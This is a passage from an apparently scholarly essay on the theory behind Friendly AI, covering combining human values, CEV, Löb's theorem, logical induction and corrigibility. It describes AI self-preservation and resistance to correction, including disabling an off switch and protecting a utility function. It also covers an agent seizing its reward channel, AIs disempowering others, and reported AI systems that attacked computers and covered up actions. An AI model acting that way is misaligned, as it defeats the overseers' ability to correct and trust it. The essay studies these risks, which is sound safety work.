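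Any consistent ranking must break one of the conditions. An AI that maximised total welfare would break quality, because it would rank the Better crowd, with about 3 billion units, above the Happy few, with 100 million. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. An AI that maximised average welfare would break dominance addition, because the newcomers in Mixed lower the average from 100 to about 1.1.

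In 2018 Eckersley concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. Learning the objective from people would not help, because a trained network that gives every outcome a score also ranks every pair. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but Eckersley thinks it is irresponsible to build one answer into a machine while people disagree so widely.

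He proposes uncertain objectives, which can take two forms. In one, the AI declines to rank some pairs. It has to leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three would imply the answer to the fourth. In the other, the AI gives each comparison a probability. Whatever the correct ranking is, it breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more.

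The AI still has to act. Eckersley suggests it might do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look harder for a clearly better option, but admits that none is ideal. If it turned its uncertainty into a single expected score for each population, it would again have a complete ranking, which would break one of the conditions.

The theorem also applies to people, since anyone with consistent and complete views about populations violates one of its conditions. But a superintelligence might have to choose between a million lives and a billion, which human planners seldom do.

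Incomplete rankings are at least compatible with Harsanyi's approach. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extended his theorem to people and societies that can't rank every pair of options, and found that a set of utilitarian rules then replaces the single one. If the village's AI accepted both ways of scaling and ranked only the pairs on which they agreed, it would put the bridge and the clinic above the school but wouldn't rank them against each other.

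Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AIs that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always disempower others, and that AIs with uncertain objectives will disempower only agents that threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim, and the second is doubtful because an AI that can't decide whether a village should build a bridge or a clinic could achieve either more easily if it controlled the village's budget.

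### Acting only where wishes agree

CEV also leaves many questions open, because the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI should stop a machine that turns people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want protection from it, but should not choose pizza toppings, because people might never agree on the best ones.

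Yudkowsky wanted a "no" to count for more than a "yes". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not urging everyone to fill their lives with them.

Very little might survive such a rule. Some critics think people share no core of values, and even if people do share one, most proposals that affect eight billion people will have determined opponents. Arbital replies that if people seemed to agree on nothing, not even on wanting to stay alive, the designers would probably have made a mistake in defining extrapolation and should try again. But it sensibly warns that a team that tried a dozen definitions would probably end up with the first one whose flaws were hidden.

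The cautious rule can also give different answers to the same choice, depending on what is described as doing nothing. Yudkowsky regards ageing as a rule of nature that he would like to abolish. If a large minority wanted people to go on ageing, the AI could treat abolition as a positive act that lacks enough support, or it could treat ageing as a harm to which most of humanity says no.

It also needs the common scale that Harsanyi's theorem lacks, because it has to compare the strength of different people's wishes. For the strong wishes of 10 per cent of humanity to cancel the weak wishes of 60 per cent, they must be about six times as strong.

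A large majority might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent from the process. He refused to forbid this in advance because that would put the programmers' judgement above humanity's. Instead, he relied on people's better nature and on the Last Judge's power to stop the AI.

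He also considered giving each person's wishes a separate domain, but rejected this as a starting point because it could not be undone. A collective procedure could later hand power to individuals, but separate individuals would have no procedure for becoming a collective again. His example was a baby, whose own extrapolated wishes might not include growing into a human adult.

### Averaging what people want now

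Goertzel (2010), who had doubts about the whole approach to Friendly AI, thought CEV went wrong before the combining step. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, he retells the story of Fred's hatred for Steve, replacing the murder with a marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie, but he also believes that sexual attraction is a bad reason to marry, and hopes to outgrow it. He doesn't know that Susie attracts him because she reminds him of his mother, and an idealised Fred would be disgusted by this. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Fred's volition doesn't include marrying her. Most people would resent an AI that acted on this, and Goertzel thinks that discovering such things for oneself is part of being human.

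In coherent aggregated volition, the AI works with the goals and beliefs people have now. It searches for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria:

- logical consistency
- compactness, meaning a short description
- average similarity to the sets that people actually hold
- evidence for the beliefs it contains

Goertzel considers this simple enough to test on small software agents. He also reports an experiment in which a reasoning program repaired inconsistent beliefs one at a time and sometimes ended up far from its original beliefs, even when a consistent set was close to them. That is a good reason to search for the nearest consistent set directly.

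But the result depends on how one measures similarity. Suppose two people give a hen's pain no weight and a third gives it a weight of 0.9. A weight of 0 minimises the average distance from their views, while a weight of 0.3 minimises the average *squared* distance. Goertzel leaves such choices open and regards this as an advantage, though he expects groups to argue over them. The demand for compactness could also work against minorities, since dropping a commitment that few people hold shortens the description and barely reduces average similarity. Because the method stays close to people's present opinions, it also tends to preserve their mistakes.

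### Wishes about other people

One version of CEV borrows a parliament that the philosopher Nick Bostrom designed for weighing moral theories. Delegates for each person negotiate, and if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random decides everything. More recently, Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt people.

Suppose 1 per cent of humanity would like to torment everyone else, and the torment is 100 times as bad for its victims as a good future would be good for them. If a good future is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, the random choice is worth at most

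0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to an ordinary person. That is slightly worse than nothing, so the majority would do better to give the tormentors the whole future in return for a promise to leave them alone. In a note that he added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use the random choice. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. His original document had allowed the programmers some mistakes in their starting procedure, but this one would have been fatal, and nobody noticed it for years.

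Cederborg argues that many other proposals share the underlying problem of giving a person no special say over other people's wishes about her. Harsanyi's sum has this problem too. If a hundred people would each gain 1 unit from tormenting someone who would lose 50, the torment raises the sum by 50 and so counts as the better outcome.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg suggests fixing this by having the AI count a preference about someone, such as Steve, only if it expresses concern for his well-being or he would approve of counting it. Fred's hatred would then have no influence, however strong it was. One respondent warned that excluding some people's preferences, or building in a moral view, makes it harder for everyone to agree on a goal for the AI. That is a real drawback, but a proposal that lets 1 per cent of humanity extort the rest would not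 attract much agreement either.

A theorem that Sen published in 1970 raises a further difficulty for an AI that ignores what people want others to do. Suppose there is one copy of an indecent novel. Prudish Paul would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewis enjoy it. Lewis would most like Paul to read it, because it might do him good, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If the AI ignores what each man wants the other to do, Lewis reads the book and Paul doesn't. Yet both would prefer Paul to read it, so the AI has broken Harsanyi's third assumption. Cederborg's exception for consent might avoid this, since Paul could agree to let Lewis's wish count if that stopped Lewis from reading the book. The AI would then have to work out which bargains billions of people would make about one another.

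## What new mathematics would be needed?

The theorems about combining people's values use fairly elementary mathematics, and the hard part is deciding which assumption to give up. Muehlhauser thought other parts of Friendly AI would need new mathematics. In an online discussion around 2012, he granted that most of the open problems were still philosophy, but he and Helm called Friendly AI a mathematical problem, not a programming one. They thought most of the work was turning questions about reflective reasoning and decision theory into mathematical questions and then answering them. He expected the first step to require new fundamental mathematics, so they wanted to hire mathematicians before programmers.

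A reader asked Muehlhauser to stop saying without justification that Friendly AI would need fundamental new mathematics. The reader thought existing mathematics seemed powerful enough to express most problems, and doubted that Friendly AI would need anything like category theory, a general language for mathematical structures developed in the 1940s. The reader expected that some difficult new results would surely be needed, but thought it was too early to call them fundamental while the subject was still so confused. Muehlhauser replied that he wasn't at all confident that anything like category theory would be necessary, and he deleted the word "fundamental". New definitions and theorems in logic and probability theory could satisfy his more modest remaining prediction.

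Muehlhauser described the expected route in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. For centuries, philosophers argued about how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does so in seconds. Muehlhauser thought each part of Friendly AI was somewhere along the same route. He also warned that a precise definition can miss part of the idea it was meant to capture. His example was Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. It turned out to leave things out, although some sophisticated people had said that it solved the problem of learning from experience.

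Only some of the mathematics proposed for Friendly AI concerns ethics. Muehlhauser's *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* listed five examples, of which two were about stating the AI's goal: deriving utility functions from realistic models of human decisions, and formalising the extrapolation of values. Two others were about improving Solomonoff induction, and the last was about the economics of self-improving machines. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, separated specifying a good goal from building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has. They judged that reliable pursuit offered the most questions that researchers could tackle at the time, and MIRI's mathematicians mostly worked on those. Their results contain no ethics and would be just as useful for building a machine whose goal was to make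 paperclips.

### Trusting a successor

An AI that rewrites its own code has to judge whether the new version will still pursue the old goal. If the AI could work out everything the new version would do, the new version would be no smarter, so the AI needs a general argument, such as "my successor acts only when it has proved that the act is safe, and whatever it proves is true". A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle to the second half of that argument.

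□*p* means "the system can prove *p*". To trust its own proofs about *p*, a system would have to prove □*p* → *p*, or "if I can prove *p*, then *p* is true". Löb showed that a system that proves this can also prove *p*. His argument uses the rules K and necessitation from deontic logic, with □ in place of O, and the further rule that □*p* implies □□*p*. It also uses a self-referential sentence *L*, which is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *p*".

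1. By construction, *L* is equivalent to □*L* → *p*.
2. Necessitation and K turn this into □*L* → (□□*L* → □*p*).
3. Since □*L* implies □□*L*, it follows that □*L* → □*p*.
4. Suppose the system also proves □*p* → *p*. Then it proves □*L* → *p*.
5. But that is equivalent to *L*, so the system has proved *L*, and necessitation gives □*L*.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give *p*.

Now let *p* be "pressing this switch is safe". An AI that trusts a successor with the same logic can prove that the switch is safe without looking at it, and can prove the same about every other switch, including the dangerous ones. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved. If the hypothesis had been false, a system that could prove "if I can prove it, it is true" would still have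 proved the hypothesis.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences like *L*. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers build most of their models of agents on these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

The successor could get around the theorem by using a weaker logic. A stronger system can often prove that a weaker one makes no mistakes, as Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff discussed in 2013, but the machine then loses some logical strength each time it rewrites itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, which could mean limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. This would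 be safer, but it rules out the unrestricted self-improvement that made the question urgent.

A more promising approach is to stop demanding proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) studies reasoners that make estimates and revise them, and argues that Löb's theorem doesn't seem to stop such a reasoner from trusting itself. ZFC, the standard set of axioms for mathematics, can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, but it can prove that every finite set of its axioms has a consistency proof. A reasoner could take this as good evidence that ZFC as a whole is consistent, and change its mind if a contradiction turned up. Soares and Fallenstein were less hopeful in 2014, because early attempts to combine logic with probability had run into many of the old obstacles.

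Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, used a probabilistic approach. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that later self. Many agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. But an agent that calculates after seeing heads will refuse, because paying can no longer gain it anything. Before the toss, that agent would therefore modify its later self to pay.

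Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells the agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before seeing the coin. Demski and colleagues proved that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. The proof takes a few lines, because for every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. But this agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee.

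A more realistic agent decides about one situation at a time, and can get stuck with a worse choice. Suppose it will press a green or red button twice, without remembering the first press, and will receive $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability *q* to its other press being green, the expected payoff is 10*q* dollars for green and 5(1 − *q*) dollars for red. Whenever *q* is below one third, it presses red, and it would do better if somebody rewrote it to press green both times. One theorem for this kind of agent assumes that it faces no such traps, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption. They then try narrower assumptions, and describe all their results as sketches.

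*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* notes that the theorem also assumes an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. It replaces this with an agent that learns, and argues that under certain conditions the agent's average preference for modifying itself shrinks to zero over time. This is not very reassuring, because the average can keep falling even if the agent once makes a mistake that later rounds can't repair, such as deleting its goal. For example, an agent that errs only on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has made 11 mistakes by round 1,024, or about 1 per cent, and its average keeps falling although the mistakes never stop.

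A commenter on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* asked whether anyone needs these theorems if part of the AI's learning algorithm stays fixed, as it does in current deep learning. Demski answered that nobody knows how to rule out agents arising inside a system whose workings people don't understand, and that those agents may have their own views about self-improvement. He also said he had lost interest in the approach through Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and more natural. He knew of nobody else still working on the problem.

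### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone who knows exactly how the machine works may still not know which chute the ball will reach, because working it out would take too long. Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance, because it assumes that anyone who knows how the machine works also knows everything that follows from it.

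In Christiano's design, Ann's final answer is already fixed, like a distant digit of π, but the AI can't compute it. The AI therefore needs a theory of how to make reasonable guesses about mathematical facts, both to understand its goal and to plan. Researchers first looked for a good set of starting probabilities for all mathematical sentences. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined one with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no program could even approximate it.

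In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a more workable standard, the logical induction criterion. They imagine a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so its price acts as a probability. A theorem prover slowly publishes proofs as trading goes on. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below a fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit, where "possible" means consistent with everything proved so far. The prices meet the criterion if no trader that runs reasonably fast can exploit the market.

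Suppose the market prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for a long list of distant digits. About one digit in ten is a 7, so buying 1,000 shares costs a trader $50 and should return about $100 once the digits are computed. The trader could make unlimited money by repeating this. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the same criterion gives the prices many other desirable properties. They come to satisfy the laws of probability, they are often high for theorems long before the prover reaches them, and they come to reflect a suitable kind of trust in the market's later prices.

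The paper includes an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow to use. A deeper limitation is that the guarantees concern the long run. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the market would still satisfy the criterion, so the criterion guarantees nothing about the price of any particular sentence on any particular day. People can discover errors about the digits of π by doing the calculation, but nobody will ever run Ann's thousand years of reflection, so an AI's bad guess about her answer might never be discovered.

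Researchers are now trying to connect this work with trust between agents. *Seeking Collaborators* reports only a limited result about self-modification for agents that reason in this way. *Abram Demski*, a project page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a plan to model human scientific and philosophical progress as one market of this kind and AI progress as another, and to study when one should trust the other. If carried out, this could eventually bear on whether people should accept an AI's conclusions about ethics.

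### When the physics changes

An AI that preserves its goal through every rewrite of its code could still lose that goal when it learns new physics. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a machine that makes diamonds. Its designers define diamond precisely, by its atomic structure, so the machine's score might be the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine can count these atoms as long as its model of the world lists atoms and their positions. When it learns quantum mechanics, its new model contains a wave function instead, and it has to find the atoms in that model before it can count them.

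Even a small correction to the machine's model of physics can change what it does. Suppose the first model treated all carbon atoms as having a mass of 12 units, and the machine then discovers that about 1.1 per cent of natural carbon has a mass of 13. If "carbon" means any atom with six protons, nothing changes. If it means atoms of mass 12, an atom counts only when it and its four neighbours all have that mass, which happens with probability 0.989⁵, or about 95 per cent. On the second reading, every natural diamond is slightly defective, and the machine has a reason to grind them up and purify the carbon. Before the discovery, nobody could have told from the machine's behaviour which reading it used.

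Peter de Blanc studied this problem in 2011 using toy models with only a few states. His method looks for the translation between the old model and the new one under which the machine's actions have the most similar effects in both, then carries the old scores across. Suppose a robot's map divides a corridor into three squares, and the robot scores 1 for standing on the last one. If a better map has six squares, the method can match each pair to one old square, so the robot scores 1 on either of the last two. But if the new map shows that the last square was really two rooms that look the same to the robot's sensors, similarity isn't enough to determine which room its designers had in mind.

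A designer could pick the reading of "diamond" that jewellers use, but choosing a reading of "person" is a moral decision. Suppose a machine that counts happy people learns enough neuroscience to run an exact copy of someone's brain on a computer. Its old model had no entry for copies, so it must decide whether there are now two happy people or one person in two places. Mathematics can list the possible translations, but learning more physics won't settle which one is right. Designs such as Leake's have an advantage because they search for a computer file, and a string of bits is easier to recognise in unfamiliar physics than a person is.

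Demski called his ideas about this "rather murky and speculative" in *Seeking Collaborators*. By January 2026 he was more hopeful, and his *understanding trust project update* puts most of that hope in *Condensation*, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts. Demski thinks it may help define notions such as agency and alignment in a way that survives a change of ontology. He describes this as a direction for research, and no theorem yet covers the diamond machine.

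### A machine inside its own world

Solomonoff induction treats the predictor as standing outside the world and receiving one bit at a time through a channel. Hutter's AIXI, the ideal agent that inspired Ku's project, also sends actions back, but it too stands outside the world. This leaves a gap when the theory is applied to real computers, which are part of their physical surroundings. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a search program to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced it.

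An agent like AIXI receives reward through its input channel, so a sufficiently capable version gets the most reward by seizing control of that channel, whatever happens in the rest of the world. It also can't apply its theory of learning to itself, because the theory requires one hypothesis to be a complete model of the world, and no machine can store a full description of a world that includes the machine and all its memory.

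Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses both difficulties. Its hypotheses can be incomplete, giving a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the act with the best worst case. The agent therefore has a rule for acting even when its hypotheses leave out many features of the world. The robot carrying medicine took the mountain road when it knew that road had a 0.7 chance of success. If it knows only that the chance is between 0.5 and 0.9, the worst case for the mountain road is 0.5 × 10 = 5, against 6 for the valley road, so it takes the valley road.

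The physicalist part replaces the boundary between agent and world by treating the agent as one of the programs that the world runs. Each hypothesis covers both the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. The agent's goal refers to programs and their outputs, not to its own inputs, so it gains nothing by tampering with its sensors. The goal also still applies when the agent's physics changes from atoms to wave functions, as long as the things people value can be described as computations. Kosoy's plan for finding a user's values depends on this.

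The original theory's mathematics required that running an additional computation never make things worse. An agent built on it could therefore value a happy mind, but could not prefer that a mind in agony did not exist. Few people would have chosen this view of suffering on ethical grounds, and it is easy to miss in a formalism meant to describe how a machine fits into its world. Researchers have since looked for versions without this restriction.

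### Revising one's own way of deciding

The reflective decision theory missing from Porter's recipe would determine how a way of making decisions would change if it were revised according to its own ideals. Updateless decision theory also concerns agents that can alter themselves, but the theorems about it give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change. Porter's recipe requires knowing when an agent does have a reason to change, and which changes are improvements.

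These aims can conflict. Suppose Fred's present utility function favours Steve's death, and his wish to stop hating is too weak to outweigh that preference. If Fred were a perfectly stable agent, he would regard becoming kinder as a malfunction and try to prevent it. Stability is desirable in an AI that already has the right goal, but as a model of how a person should grow, it assumes that there is nothing to learn. Demski hopes to reconcile the two aims with a theory of agents that serve people who don't yet know their own values, but he has not published one.

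Part of the missing theory is certainly mathematical. To compare its options, an agent must work out what would happen if it took actions that its program will not produce. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed, so defecting gains 1 whatever the copy does. Both therefore defect and receive 1 each, although identical programs always make the same move and would have received 2 each by cooperating.

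If the other player makes the same move only 98 per cent of the time, an agent that takes the resemblance into account expects 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 from cooperating and 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04 from defecting. No accepted theory determines when an agent should reason like this, or what counts as a copy if the other program is written in a different language. Löb's theorem helps in one special case. Consider a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two such programs meet, a proof that both cooperate would cause them to cooperate, and both programs can prove this. They can therefore prove □*p* → *p*, where *p* is "both programs cooperate". By Löb's theorem they can prove *p*, so they cooperate. Critch extended the result to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

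The other part is the choice of ideals. In the equation for repeated reflection, they belong in *F*, the person's way of responding to arguments. Mathematicians have had the tools to study such equations for over a century, but this one isn't useful yet because nobody knows which *F* to put in it. Muehlhauser's critic was right on this point, since existing mathematics can express the problem well enough.

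### What changed when AI began proving theorems

For most of this period, a handful of people did all of this mathematics by hand. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Machines can now settle questions that mathematicians could not answer for more than 160 years, so a shortage of people able to prove hard theorems is much less of an obstacle to Friendly AI than it was in 2012.

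The certificate depends on four conditions, and the first is that the *statement* is right. In ordinary notation, it is that

if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½,

where ζ is a function that Bernhard Riemann used to study the primes. Experts in Lean and in number theory had carefully checked the formal version, which was already in Mathlib, a shared library of verified mathematics. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers accepted the argument, and two of those checkers come with a proof that they can never accept a false one. That proof relies on set theory, which fits the lesson of Löb's theorem that confidence in a formal system has to come from outside it.

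People could trust the result before they understood the argument. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had passed his own checks by 21 November. A day later, his draft guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. The mathematicians could wait for the explanation because they already agreed on what the theorem meant.

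Some open problems about agents are now in a similar position. A researcher could write down a set of assumptions about a learning agent and ask an AI to prove that the agent will not want to modify itself, or to find a counterexample. The researcher could do the same with Kosoy's conjecture about perfect agents, whose first version had a flaw that an AI might have found within minutes. Work that Demski expected to take years could go much faster, although a proof would not show that any real machine satisfies its assumptions.

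The ethical half of the programme has no equivalent of the one-line statement about ζ. An AI could prove theorems about Leake's formal goal, for example that forging Ann's file would take a certain amount of computing power. It could not prove that the goal matches what people would want on reflection, because what they would want is not written in mathematics. Nor could a panel of experts vet the definition as they vetted the Riemann hypothesis, since moral philosophers don't agree on which of Nadia's two futures represents her real values the way number theorists agree on what ζ is. AI systems' ability to draft better definitions themselves depends on how good they are at philosophy, which is harder to check than a proof.

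Mathematicians have sometimes turned a vague idea into an exact one that nearly everybody accepts. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others proposed very different definitions of what it means to compute something by following rules. The definitions covered exactly the same functions, which persuaded most people that they had captured the original idea. Definitions of idealised values could be tested in a similar way. If several independent definitions gave the same answers, that would be evidence that they described something real, and AI provers could compare them quickly. The early signs are not encouraging, since Ku's and Kosoy's methods may already give different answers about whether Fred wants Steve dead.

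## Does a safe AI need a finished theory of ethics?

An AI that relied on the wrong definition of Fred's values could kill Steve. When ordinary software has a fault, somebody usually notices and repairs it. People who think a superintelligence needs a complete theory of ethics argue that, unlike ordinary software, it would search for high-scoring plans far more thoroughly than its designers could, and it might not let them repair it.

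### One bad plan in a million

Suppose a machine scores the plans it considers and carries out the one with the highest score. The scores match what people want except for one plan in a million, which is disastrous but scores higher than any good plan, like the plan to cover the solar system in tiny smiley faces. If the machine compares 100 plans, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a disastrous one and carrying it out. If it compares 10 million, the chance is 99.995 per cent, even though its goal is the same. Engineers who checked 10,000 plans by hand would have about a 99 per cent chance of missing the fault.

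Leaving a value out of an AI's goal also does more harm as the AI becomes more powerful. Suppose a society's well-being is its health multiplied by its freedom, and it has 10 units of effort to divide between them. With 5 on each, its well-being is 25. If an AI with the goal of maximising health can move only one unit from freedom to health, well-being falls to 6 × 4 = 24. If it can move all five, well-being falls to 10 × 0 = 0.

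This AI would also have a motive to resist correction, since it expects a health score of 10 if nobody interferes and 5 if its designers restore the balance. AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any advanced AI would very likely try to protect its utility function. A superintelligent one might succeed, so its designers may get only one attempt at getting the function right.

Tests cover only the plans that people think of, so confidence about other plans has to come from understanding why the goal is right. Engineers trust a bridge to carry a load nobody has tried because they have a theory of stress and materials. According to this argument, a superintelligence's goal needs the same kind of support, and only a theory of ethics can provide it.

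One reply is that the machine doesn't have to take the top-scoring plan. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, suggested in 2016 that it could choose at random from, say, the best-scoring 1 per cent. If it considers a billion plans and 1,000 of them are disastrous, choosing among the top 10 million cuts the chance of disaster from near certainty to 1 in 10,000. But a machine that made 10,000 such choices would still have a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. It would also miss most of the best plans, which its owners might not accept if their rivals used less cautious machines.

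### Theory that grows with the machines

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, take the danger seriously but doubt that anyone can guarantee safety. A proof that an AI will stay friendly would need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of friendliness. It might also need a formal description of the physical world, and physicists have no complete theory to base one on. Goertzel and Pitt therefore try only to improve the odds, by teaching a young AI ethics through experience and conversation, slowing the early stages of its self-improvement, and surrounding it with other AIs that could restrain it.

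They would also revise ethical theory at each stage, based on what the latest systems did. The machine that compares plans shows why this might work. If its makers increased its power gradually, it would at some point be comparing 100,000 plans and choosing a disastrous one about one time in ten. Its makers could learn from those failures while it was still weak enough to stop. If they went straight from 100 plans to 10 million, they would see almost no disastrous choices before the change.

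In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt concluded that researchers should build advanced AI sooner rather than later, because slow computers would keep progress gradual. They saw no danger of practical work outpacing ethical theory. That judgement has not held up well. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not supposed to take. He describes researchers working out the causes afterwards. AI systems are still weak enough for people to investigate, as Goertzel and Pitt hoped, but the ethical theory that was supposed to advance alongside them still exists only in drafts.

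### If there is no common core

The argument from bad plans assumes that there are human values for a goal to match. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that a society has a hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse. Leibo and colleagues think societies work despite lasting disagreement because they have ways of settling or preventing conflicts. In their view, an AI should learn what each community considers appropriate in each setting. For example, a comedy writer's assistant can say things that a teaching assistant shouldn't. Some of these norms are written laws, but nobody can fully state others, such as how close to stand to someone during a conversation. They suspect that a search for the values everyone shares would end with one group imposing its own.

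Leibo and colleagues also think that fears of machines taking instructions too literally are outdated. In an example from 2016, a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Researchers expected to have to build such distinctions into the robot's reward function. A language model has already learned from vast amounts of human writing that somebody probably wants the phone back, and its owner can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. When such a model goes wrong, they say, it tends to stop following the role it was given.

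They are right about what the models know. But they were confident partly because the most powerful systems of 2024 had learned by imitating people, not by reinforcement learning. Since then AI companies have greatly expanded training that rewards models for results, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Claude Why*. A model trained this way is more like the machine that compares plans.

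Yudkowsky could answer that CEV never required people to agree about everything, since the AI was to act only where their wishes cohered. A more serious reply is that people follow norms partly because others can punish violations. A superintelligence that nobody could punish would follow norms only if it cared about doing so, and its designers would have to make it care. Norms can also support cruelty, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. An AI that followed all the norms of a slave-owning society would return runaways to their owners.

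### Settling for less than a theory

Two proposals from 2026 would give an AI some ethical content without a complete account of human values. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) oppose having AI learn from people's combined preferences, because people reward flattery and share false stories more readily than true ones. They propose a minimum standard that no community could vote to remove. The AI's objective would be competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, and it would have to be accurate, honest and lawful. It could still adapt its manners to local custom and write a persuasive sales pitch, as long as it didn't make up a satisfied customer.

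Engineers could check each part of this standard without asking people what they like. For example, forecasting scores measure accuracy. Honesty is a strict limit because an AI that optimised only for results would learn that some lies improve them. Patients who overrate a treatment, for instance, are more likely to keep taking it. If honesty were weighed against other aims, a good enough result would outweigh it.

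This is a sensible minimum, but it leaves out most of ethics. Returning a runaway slave was once lawful, and an AI could have done it competently and honestly. Kazeev and Phan reply that the AI need not carry out every lawful request, and that separate safeguards should stop it doing lawful harm. But those safeguards need some definition of harm, which the four standards don't supply.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, with people and communities deciding for themselves what flourishing is. They compare current safety work to psychology in the period when it mostly studied illness. Models now refuse more than 97 per cent of harmful requests, but a model that does this can still flatter its users or waste their time.

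This works well for the smoker who keeps failing to quit. He can ask the AI in advance to help him stop, so no algorithm has to infer his values from the cigarettes he accepts. It helps Nadia less, because she hasn't decided how much a hen's pain matters, and it gives the hen no say. Laukkonen and colleagues present their proposal as an addition to safety work, so other safety work has to deal with the disastrous plans.

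### Keeping the AI correctable

An AI's goal doesn't have to be right the first time if people can change it later. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. But an AI that simply maximises a goal, such as delivering medicine, has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't deliver medicine while it is off.

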